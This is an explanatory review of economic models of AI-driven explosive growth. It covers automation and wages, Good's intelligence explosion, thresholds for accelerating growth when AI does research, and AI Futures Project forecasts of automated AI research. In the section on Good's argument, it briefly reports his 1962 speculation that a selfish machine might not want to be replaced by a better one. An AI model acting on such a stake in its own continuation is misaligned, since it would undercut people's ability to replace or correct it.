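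Consumption could grow quickly even if automation did not reach every kind of production. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines unaided, but people are still needed to produce what households consume. If capital earns a third of the income in consumer industries and the capital stock grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by about 10% a year and the labour share in those industries stays at two thirds. This combination depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one. If they were harder to substitute for each other, the shortage of workers would hold consumption back.

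Full automation does not require a sudden breakthrough either. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, a machine that can do any job exists from the start but costs too much. As capital accumulates and wages rise, building one eventually pays. If capital earns a third of income, this happens once capital per worker exceeds half the machine's price. A $3 million machine would become worthwhile at $1.5 million of capital per worker, compared with about $424,000 in the United States. If capital per worker grew 2% a year, reaching that level would take about 64 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point, whether or not it is close. Their argument assumes that such a machine is possible at some price and that wages keep rising until then.

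### Growth before full automation

Partial automation could also bring a burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine that machines do all but a fraction *f* of tasks almost for free, and that everyone moves to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ *f*)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at one half, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 100. Spread over 15 years, that is 36% a year; over 50 years, it is less than 10%. Automating half the tasks only quadruples output. These figures assume practically unlimited machine labour. If machines supplied only nine times as much work as people do, output could rise at most tenfold.

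*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, simulates how such a transition might unfold. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks with more "digital workers" on each. The extra output pays for further investment. The default value of σ is about 0.6, so the tasks left to people still limit output.

In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year once AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt whether AI will ever get beyond 30% of tasks, and displaced workers cannot move to other work. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East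 Asian economies grew at their peak.

The simulation's other results are a reason for caution. In it, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Either investors missed a large opportunity or they saw obstacles that the model omits. The model leaves out robots, for example, and treats manual and cognitive tasks alike. But it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. The simulation's dates and growth rates deserve little trust, but it does show that growth can speed up before AI can do everything, even with moderate bottlenecks.

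### Human thought as the bottleneck

People have been automating work for more than a century, yet American growth has held steady. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy asks why AI should be different.

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) argue in *Hardware and Software* that all production requires physical action and instructions for it. They call whatever performs the action "hardware", including human muscles, and whatever supplies the instructions "software", including human thought. Within each category people and machines can replace each other, but hardware cannot replace software. For example, a crane can replace the muscles of a hundred labourers, but someone still has to decide where the load goes.

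Machines replaced human muscle in the Industrial Revolution, which left human thought as the bottleneck. Human thought grows only with the number of people and their skills, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a program. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect growth to rise about tenfold once AI can do all the essential thinking. In their US data for 1968 to 2019, digital software supplied a growing share of the instructions used in production, but improvements in human skills contributed most to growth, with digital software second. These results fit their account of how the bottleneck arose, but cannot show that software will one day replace human thought altogether.

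In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a summary for non-economists, Growiec suggests that economic growth could eventually match the growth of computing power. Growiec and colleagues cite evidence that computing capacity has grown by 58% a year since the 1980s. An economy probably could not keep up that pace. Computing has been able to outgrow the rest of the economy partly because it is a small share of it, with information-processing equipment accounting for less than 2% of American GDP. Once computers and robots made up most of the capital stock, their growth would depend on how much output the economy could reinvest in them and how quickly they improved.

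Clancy doubted that AI would speed up growth, because firms have long responded to rising wages by automating whatever work remained, and growth has not accelerated. Tamay Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, whereas one AI system might take over many tasks at once. Assuming AI can do most or all human work, Besiroglu put the chance of growth being at least ten times faster for a decade at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. In their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

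### Wages and the labour share

The labour share could collapse even if wages rose a good deal. Suppose workers now receive two thirds of income and the economy grows by 30% a year for 15 years. If total wages tripled over that time, the labour share would fall to about 4%.

Wages could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups gain from specialising, and total wages for the existing population rise, although some workers may lose.

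Wages can fall if investors move capital from workers' tools into robots. If capital earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only when technology there improves more than half as fast as robots do. For example, if robots improve by 10% a year, that technology has to improve by more than 5% a year. Scarce land makes workers worse off, because robots compete with them for it.

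In Korinek and Suh's (2024) model, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages also depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. While automation is slow, the growing stock of machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. When automation outpaces capital accumulation, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. In their simulations where automation becomes complete, wages rise at first and then fall. Trammell and Korinek accept the initial rise but point out that the final wage level depends on assumptions that existing data cannot settle.

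Restrepo's model gives a simple upper limit on pay once AI can do any job. If the computing power needed to do a translator's work costs $8,000 a year, no employer will pay a translator more than that for the same work. Computing power still has other uses, so people who save some of it have a positive wage. Output in the long run is

output = *a* × (computing power + computing power that human work saves)

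where *a* is the output from one unit of computing power. Only the first term in the brackets grows without limit. GDP then grows at the same rate as computing power, while wages level off. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so his model does not say whether GDP would grow at 3% or 30%.

People might keep some jobs. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if growth cannot continue indefinitely without more of it, as with energy production or logistics, and "supplementary" if growth can continue without it, as perhaps with hospitality or the arts. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but some supplementary work may never be worth the computing power. Wages for that work would still be limited by the cost of the computing needed to do it, because any higher wage would make automation worthwhile.

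Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. A representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. In a competitive economy, their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much, because otherwise moving them into the zone would raise total output. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that has become more expensive, though Restrepo expects AI to make these less scarce. The argument also applies only to workers as a group. Someone who earns a premium because AI cannot yet do one essential task could lose it suddenly when a better algorithm can do that task.

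### Human-made goods, natural resources and robots

People may prefer humans to provide some services. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as possible examples. People still spend a good deal of money on horses and sailboats, even though cars and motorboats have replaced them for most uses. Korinek and Suh write that society could also reserve "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even when full automation is possible.

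Restrepo doubts that the preference for human services would persist if machines were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for sport, where spectators want to see what people can do. The effect on growth depends on how households divide their spending. If they always spent a tenth of their money on human services whose quantity never grew, and everything else grew by 30% a year, total growth would still be about 27% a year. But if they bought human and machine-made services in nearly fixed proportions, spending would shift towards the human ones as these became relatively more expensive, and growth would slow sharply.

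Natural resources are a second possible limit. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that this share is not rising noticeably. If the share were 5% after full automation, and all other inputs could be reproduced, long-run growth would equal the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. Technology that improved by 1% a year would then support 20% growth, compared with about 1.5% when the economy also depends on a fixed workforce. If the resource share were 20%, growth would be 5%.

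It is uncertain whether the share would stay low. Humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface, so it could keep growing at present rates for a long time. But if it grew by 30% a year, it would reach the limit set by sunlight in about 32 years. Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that energy is much harder to replace with other inputs in the short run than in the long run. Explosive growth would leave little time to make that change.

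The need for capable robots is the most serious of the three objections in the near term, because AI has advanced faster in cognitive work than in physical work. Restrepo counts the machines and energy needed for physical work as part of computing power, which is reasonable for the long run but assumes that capable robots have been developed. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of $15,000 per machine worker excludes robots, although they note that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000. If every machine worker needed such a robot, growth in their model would fall from 30% to about 7% a year, before subtracting wear and tear. Mass production could make robots much cheaper, and many jobs do not need them.

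*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work. A shortage of robots would then benefit manual workers for a while at the expense of office workers. It would also make robots very profitable to build, but people would have to do much of the building until there were enough robots to do it.

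## The view that automated research would make growth keep accelerating

Robots that build robots would make an economy grow fast, but at a steady rate unless the technology behind them kept improving. If machines also did the research, each improvement could help produce the next, and the growth rate might keep rising. The idea dates from the 1950s, and economists have since worked out a condition for this acceleration that they can compare with data.

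### Good's argument

The British mathematician Irving John Good made this argument several times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over every problem in science and technology and nobody needed to work. Good (1962) considered that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

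The best-known version appeared in a 1965 essay by Irving John Good. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the idea to that essay, although the 1959 version already contains it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

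The last step depends on how large the successive improvements are and how long each one takes. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the next adds five percentage points, the one after that two and a half, and so on. The machines keep improving, but none is ever 20% better than the first.

### When self-improvement speeds up

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, published in 2019, reduced Good's argument to a single equation. With β for diminishing returns, it is

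yearly gain in ability = ability^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by ability gives the growth rate:

growth rate of ability = 1 ÷ ability^β

In this equation, β is the net result of two effects. A more capable machine is better at research, which lowers β, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, which raises it.

- **β below zero.** The growth rate rises with ability. If β is −0.5, ability that has quadrupled grows twice as fast. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that ability becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If ability starts at one, that date is two years away.
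- **β equal to zero.** Ability grows at a constant rate, so it doubles at regular intervals.
- **β above zero.** The growth rate falls as ability rises. If β is one, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Ability still increases without limit, but only by the same amount each year.

When Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he was therefore in effect assuming that β is negative. A machine can keep improving itself indefinitely without an explosion if improvements get harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them.

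### The feedback loop that ended around 1880

Growth has sped up over long periods before, and Davidson (2021) argues from this history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that it could do so again. World output grew by about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson attributes much of this acceleration to a loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World population also doubled faster over time, which fits this account. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, it took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

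Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became richer. Extra output no longer produced extra researchers, and growth in those countries settled at a roughly constant rate. Machines that could do any job would restore the feedback loop between output and research, because an economy can spend its output on more machines, much as it once spent it on feeding more people.

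The history supports the argument only loosely. Figures for ancient output are very uncertain, and most research attributes faster growth to a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, not a smooth acceleration over millennia. Davidson thought the feedback loop had likely mattered but acknowledged that it was not the full explanation. He estimated a more than 10% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year at some point this century. That figure combines an over 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with an over one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does.

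### Automation in the idea production function

Davidson's example of robots that can do every job leaves open what happens when machines do only part of the research. Aghion and colleagues addressed this by dividing the work in the idea production function into tasks, some of which machines do and the rest people. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks:

- If σ is below one, automating a fixed set of tasks makes technology more advanced than it would otherwise have been but does not raise its long-run growth rate, because people remain the scarce input.
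- If σ is exactly one, a permanent increase in the automated share raises the long-run growth rate.
- If σ is above one, people are not a necessary input to research at all, and accumulating capital is enough to make growth accelerate without limit under fairly general conditions.

Aghion and colleagues considered the low σ most natural. Even then, growth can continue without more people if automation never stops. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and the number of researchers per task grows exponentially.

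With σ equal to one, they also found that growth could accelerate to a singularity while people still did some of the tasks in both production and research. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reported that Philip Trammell had found and corrected an error in the published proof. Jones then gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced a simpler proof. Despite the error, the published condition for accelerating growth was correct. It involves a feedback loop in which better ideas raise output, some of the output becomes capital, and the capital does more research. Growth accelerates if a 1% gain in ideas leads, through this loop, to a further gain of more than 1%.

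An explosion in machine intelligence would not automatically cause an explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues consider a machine that becomes unboundedly good at cognitive tasks in an economy that also needs physical ones. Physical work then limits production, so the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the machine can also invent ways to make physical work vastly more productive, and the laws of physics may prevent that for some essential processes.

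### Two loops and one condition

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended this work by treating research on software and on chips separately from other research. These two fields matter because they determine how much work AI can do:

AI labour = software quality × chip quality × number of chips

Software quality here means how much work a program gets out of a given amount of computing power. In each sector, AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. An earlier presentation of the model, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, combines the two as

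effective labour = people^(1 − *f*) × AI labour^*f*

If AI does 20% of the tasks, for example, doubling AI labour raises effective labour by 15%.

The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. For example, better software gets more work out of existing chips, some of that work goes into designing better chips, and those chips provide more computing power for software research. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips, which allow more research and production.

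Growth eventually accelerates without limit if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services | – |
| fS | Share of tasks that AI does in software research | – |
| fH | Share of tasks that AI does in chip (hardware) research | – |
| fA | Share of tasks that AI does in all other research | – |
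| βS | Diminishing returns to software research | about 1 |
| βH | Diminishing returns to chip research | 0.2 |
| βA | Diminishing returns to other research | 3.1 |
| α | Capital's share of income before AI, so that 1 − α is the labour share | about 0.4 |

Unlike the β in Good's equation, these values measure only how much harder ideas become to find. They are also calculated with λ, which reflects how well researchers work in parallel, set to one. The value for other research, 3.1, is the inverse of the economy-wide ratio of λ to β (about one third).

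Each term shows how much one part of the economy adds to the growth of AI labour. Suppose AI labour grows by 1% a year while the number of people stays the same.

1. Effort in software research grows by fS per cent. Technology in any field can keep growing at the growth rate of research effort divided by β, so software improves by fS/βS per cent a year.
2. In the same way, chips improve by fH/βH per cent a year.
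3. In production, AI labour raises output directly. Labour accounts for a share 1 − α of production, so the immediate effect is (1 − α) × fY per cent. But higher output also pays for more buildings and equipment, which eventually multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − α) and leaves fY.
4. Other research makes the whole economy more productive by fA/βA per cent a year. The same extra investment multiplies this too, giving fA/((1 − α)βA).

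The last two steps increase output, which lets the economy buy more chips. AI labour is the product of software quality, chip quality and the number of chips, so the four terms can be added together. If the sum is 0.5, growth of 1% in AI labour leads to only another 0.5%, and the feedback fades. If the sum is more than one, each round of growth is larger than the last.

### How much automation would be enough

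With the baseline values, the condition becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

If AI did the same share *f* of tasks everywhere, the sum would be 7.54*f*, which exceeds one once *f* is above about 13%. Other patterns of automation have very different thresholds.

| Where AI does tasks | Sum of the terms | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54*f* | 13% |
| Software and chip research only | 6*f* | 17% |
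| Chip research only | 5*f* | 20% |
| Production and other research, but not software or chip research | 1.54*f* | 65% |
| Software research only | *f* | 100% |
| Production only | *f* | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.54*f* | Out of reach |

The row with the 65% threshold corresponds to the condition that Aghion and colleagues found in 2019, which did not separate software and chips from other technology. Adding those two fields lowers the threshold to 13%.

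Full automation of software research alone is right at the edge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows why. If machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as many machine researchers. In the idea production function, this gives

yearly gain in software = constant × software^(1 + λ − β)

With λ and β both equal to one, the exponent is one, and software improves at a constant rate because the extra researchers exactly offset the greater difficulty of finding improvements. Any automation elsewhere, or a slightly lower βS, would make progress accelerate, though estimates of βS fall on both sides of one.

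Automating production alone is at the edge too. This is the economy in which machines build machines without better technology, and growth is steady.

As automation approaches the threshold, each further increase in it raises growth by more. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate of output, and automating 13% would remove the limit on that rate.

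The 13% threshold is harder to meet than it sounds, because the model weights tasks by what they cost. An AI that did 13% of everyone's tasks would fall short if those tasks took little time. In competitive markets, AI that met the threshold in production would earn about 13% of what labour earns now, or 8% of national income, which is about $2.3 trillion a year in the United States.

The thresholds also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so tasks that only people can do never become an absolute barrier. Past automation gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Aghion and colleagues point out that it implies that growth rates and the capital share rise as machines take over more tasks, whereas both were fairly stable through the twentieth century. With a lower elasticity, the tasks that still need people would weaken the feedback as AI labour grew, although Davidson and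 colleagues find that automating further tasks fast enough could offset this.

### Why chip research counts for so much

At the 13% threshold, chip research provides about two thirds of the total. Automating a task in chip research adds five times as much to the sum as automating one in production, and about nine times as much as automating one in research outside software and chips. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a ratio of about ten to one between chip research and production, but the baseline values imply five.)

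The baseline value of βH is only 0.2, even though each doubling of transistor density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase over four decades is about 7% a year, and it sustained improvement of about 35% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives 0.2. The same division for the economy as a whole gives 3.1.

Diminishing returns to research are much weaker for chips than for software or the rest of the economy. After chips have become twice as good, doubling their performance again in the same time takes about 15% more research effort. For software, it takes twice the effort, and for productivity in the rest of the economy, more than eight times. Extra machine researchers therefore achieve most in chip research. Better chips then provide more AI labour for both chip research and every other sector.

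The figure for chips may be too favourable. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that chip research also uses equipment and materials. If human thought makes up 60% of the inputs, automating all of it would have an effect of about 3 instead of 5. Using 3 in the condition would raise the threshold for automation everywhere from 13% to 18%. They then double the figure to about 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements get used up. Chips may also be approaching physical limits, which would lower the figure further by an amount they do not estimate. If chip research became as difficult as software research is now, with βH equal to one, the threshold would be 28%.

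All the values of β also come from research done by people. Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas might get harder to find, and AI would affect them differently. Human researchers have to spend increasingly long learning what others have discovered, and a machine that could absorb much more of the literature might avoid that problem. But if the easiest discoveries in a field have already been made, machines would also be left with the harder ones. The historical data do not separate these causes, so β could turn out lower for AI than for people, though probably still too large to ignore.

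Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate, in what they called a rough research note. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put it at about 50% if only software research is automated, about 75% if chip design is automated too, and about 90% if robots also build the chips. The order is more informative than the exact numbers, because it shows that acceleration becomes more likely as more of the process is automated. The later stages also require more physical work, however.

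### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues simulated how fast growth might accelerate, using a simple model calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The four terms of the condition then sum to about 1.33: 1 from software research, 0.25 from chip research, 0.05 from production and 0.03 from other research. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years.

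The result is striking because AI does so little outside software research. Without that 5%, the model would be exactly at the threshold. Most of the margin above the threshold comes from chip research, so the result is sensitive to the value of βH. Davidson and colleagues describe the calculation as illustrative and leave out the bottlenecks that would arise if human tasks were hard to replace.

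The simulation also starts from unusually fast growth. The stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. A feedback loop starting at these rates has to speed up far less to produce very fast growth than one starting from the 2% or 3% a year of a modern economy.

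### Why the condition gives no date

The condition determines *whether* growth eventually accelerates without limit, and says nothing about *when*. The simplest equation shows how much the timing can vary. When β is negative,

time to the singularity = 1 ÷ (initial growth rate × size of β)

If ability starts growing at 100% a year, the singularity is about three years away when β is −0.3 and 50 years away when β is −0.02, although growth accelerates without limit in both cases. If β is −0.3 but growth starts at 3% a year, the singularity is about 111 years away. Davidson and colleagues also note that an economy only just over the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. Its growth might look ordinary for much of that time.

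The condition also takes the automated shares as given, so it leaves out when AI will be able to do 13% of all tasks and how long companies will then take to use it. A forecast of explosive growth has to add those delays to the time the feedback takes to build up.

A growth model with a singularity, where output becomes infinite at a finite date, must stop describing reality by that date because some limit it leaves out will have taken over. The model could still be useful before then. If growth accelerated for several years and then levelled off far above its starting point, the economy could change enormously.

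*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that real feedback loops are less likely to approach a singularity than such models suggest, because each cycle takes time. If developing a new generation of AI always took at least a month, six years would allow at most 72 generations. Each might be far better than the last, but 72 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. A singularity would require the time per generation to shrink towards zero, but training runs, experiments and chip factories all limit how short it can get.

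A minimum time per generation would not rule out accelerating growth. If the growth rate of ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of ability, growth accelerates forever without reaching a singularity. In one such case, ability that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one period, 168 after two and more than a million after three. The common equations with a fixed exponent exclude this possibility because any faster-than-exponential growth in them ends in a singularity.

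The paper also notes that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour more than one in intelligence. In them, better software lets the same chips do more work of the same quality. If research could also make machines more intelligent, progress might be faster than the models imply.

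## The view that AI research will be automated within a few years

We can't tell when the condition for accelerating growth will be met without estimating when AI will take over research. The best-known estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

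AI research could plausibly be automated early. Its results are often quick to check, and AI companies can use a new model on their own work without waiting for customers, regulators or robots. AI that writes code faster also speeds up further progress, because it lets researchers run more experiments on how to improve AI.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wrote that for ten years critics had named one limit of current methods after another, and developers had overcome them. He took two remaining limits seriously, which are that models do not keep learning on the job as people do and that they need far more data than people do to learn a skill. But he doubted that developers had to remove either one before AI could greatly speed up AI research. A company might make up for both by training its models on the experience of all its deployed agents. The record is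 a good reason not to assume that any particular limit is permanent, but it gives little idea of how long the next one will take to overcome.

### From coding to research to all cognitive work

The group's AI Futures Model simulates research at a leading AI company in three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

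Faster coding speeds up research by a limited amount, because experiments also need computing power and the company has a limited supply. Better research taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. The second stage therefore ends when AI also matches the best human researcher's taste, at which point it is a Superhuman AI Researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding helps.

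In the third stage, machines do all the AI research. They produce Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and may later produce superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

Only the first two milestones concern AI research itself. To estimate when the third will be reached, the group has to translate skill at AI research into skill at everything else, using a method it calls very rough. The pace of the third stage also varies across the simulations. In the December 2025 version, progress accelerated through better research taste alone in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last unless the company also added computing power.

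### Dating the Automated Coder

Since August 2026, the forecasters have used three separate trends to decide how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder.

The original trend was METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

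The shape of the trend matters more. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the group expects each doubling to take less time than the last. With Kokotajlo's settings of December 2025, assuming a constant doubling time instead would have delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that sets the trend's shape can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

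The second trend, which the group favours most, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It is harder to measure than the time horizon, but the forecasters find it easier to say what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

The third is the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points that the best models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The best models now gain about 15 points a year, but the forecasters expect revenue to grow more slowly than this pattern implies, by five to seven times a year. They must again guess what level of revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so it can rise for reasons unrelated to the models' ability.

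In August the three trends gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have favoured values that confirmed its existing views.

### The uplift forecast step by step

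A simple version of the uplift forecast needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speed-up at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that it grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and a target uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would reach 3 after 5 months, 5 after 10 months, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20, then pass 20 in May 2028.

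The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at Kokotajlo's values.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
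| Target of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Target of 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

The uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the two low values are the ends of a range that METR measured and thinks is too low. Although these values differ widely, the date changes by less than three years across them. Raising the target from 20 to 100 adds only a year. An error in the doubling time changes the length of the whole forecast in proportion, and the doubling time is hard to estimate from only a few surveys.

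A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update asked why a speed-up of any size should mean that a company could do without its programmers. A company could get a large speed-up and still need them. If AI did 95% of the coding almost instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their usual speed, coding would go about 20 times faster, but the company would finish nothing without its programmers because nobody else could do the last 5%.

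The forecasters avoid this problem in the full model by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. They think it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important part of the work, which is a reasonable view over the long run. But the date of the Automated Coder depends on when AI masters the last few tasks, and the uplift trend cannot show when that will happen.

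### How the forecasts have moved

The group became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates.

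Since then the forecasters have revised their medians for the Automated Coder several times.

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the group had corrected its method. With Lifland's settings, the difference was about five years. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it automated coding. The earlier model had neglected diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Three other changes each added about a year: new estimates for the time-horizon trend, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and counting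 the computing power that experiments need. Kokotajlo still intuitively favoured earlier dates, but he mostly deferred to the model.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier, this time because of new evidence. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new AI models, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. By August, Kokotajlo's median was earlier than the simple uplift forecast of May 2028, partly because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development.

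The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. He and Kokotajlo used the same model and had seen much the same evidence, but their medians were more than two years apart.

The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and the group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. He then expected faster progress than any of the other forecasters and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November, all of them expected one in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance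 that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates gave late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.
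- Keeping only the simulations of the AI Futures Model that matched the speed-up of 1.7 gave a median of February 2027. The date became later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic and its staff, so an error in that evidence would shift several of the dates together. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. The last method also relies on simulations that looked like outliers in August. Favouring them is right if the new estimate is sound, but a model in which the present situation was so unlikely may also be wrong about the next year. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they had reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed.

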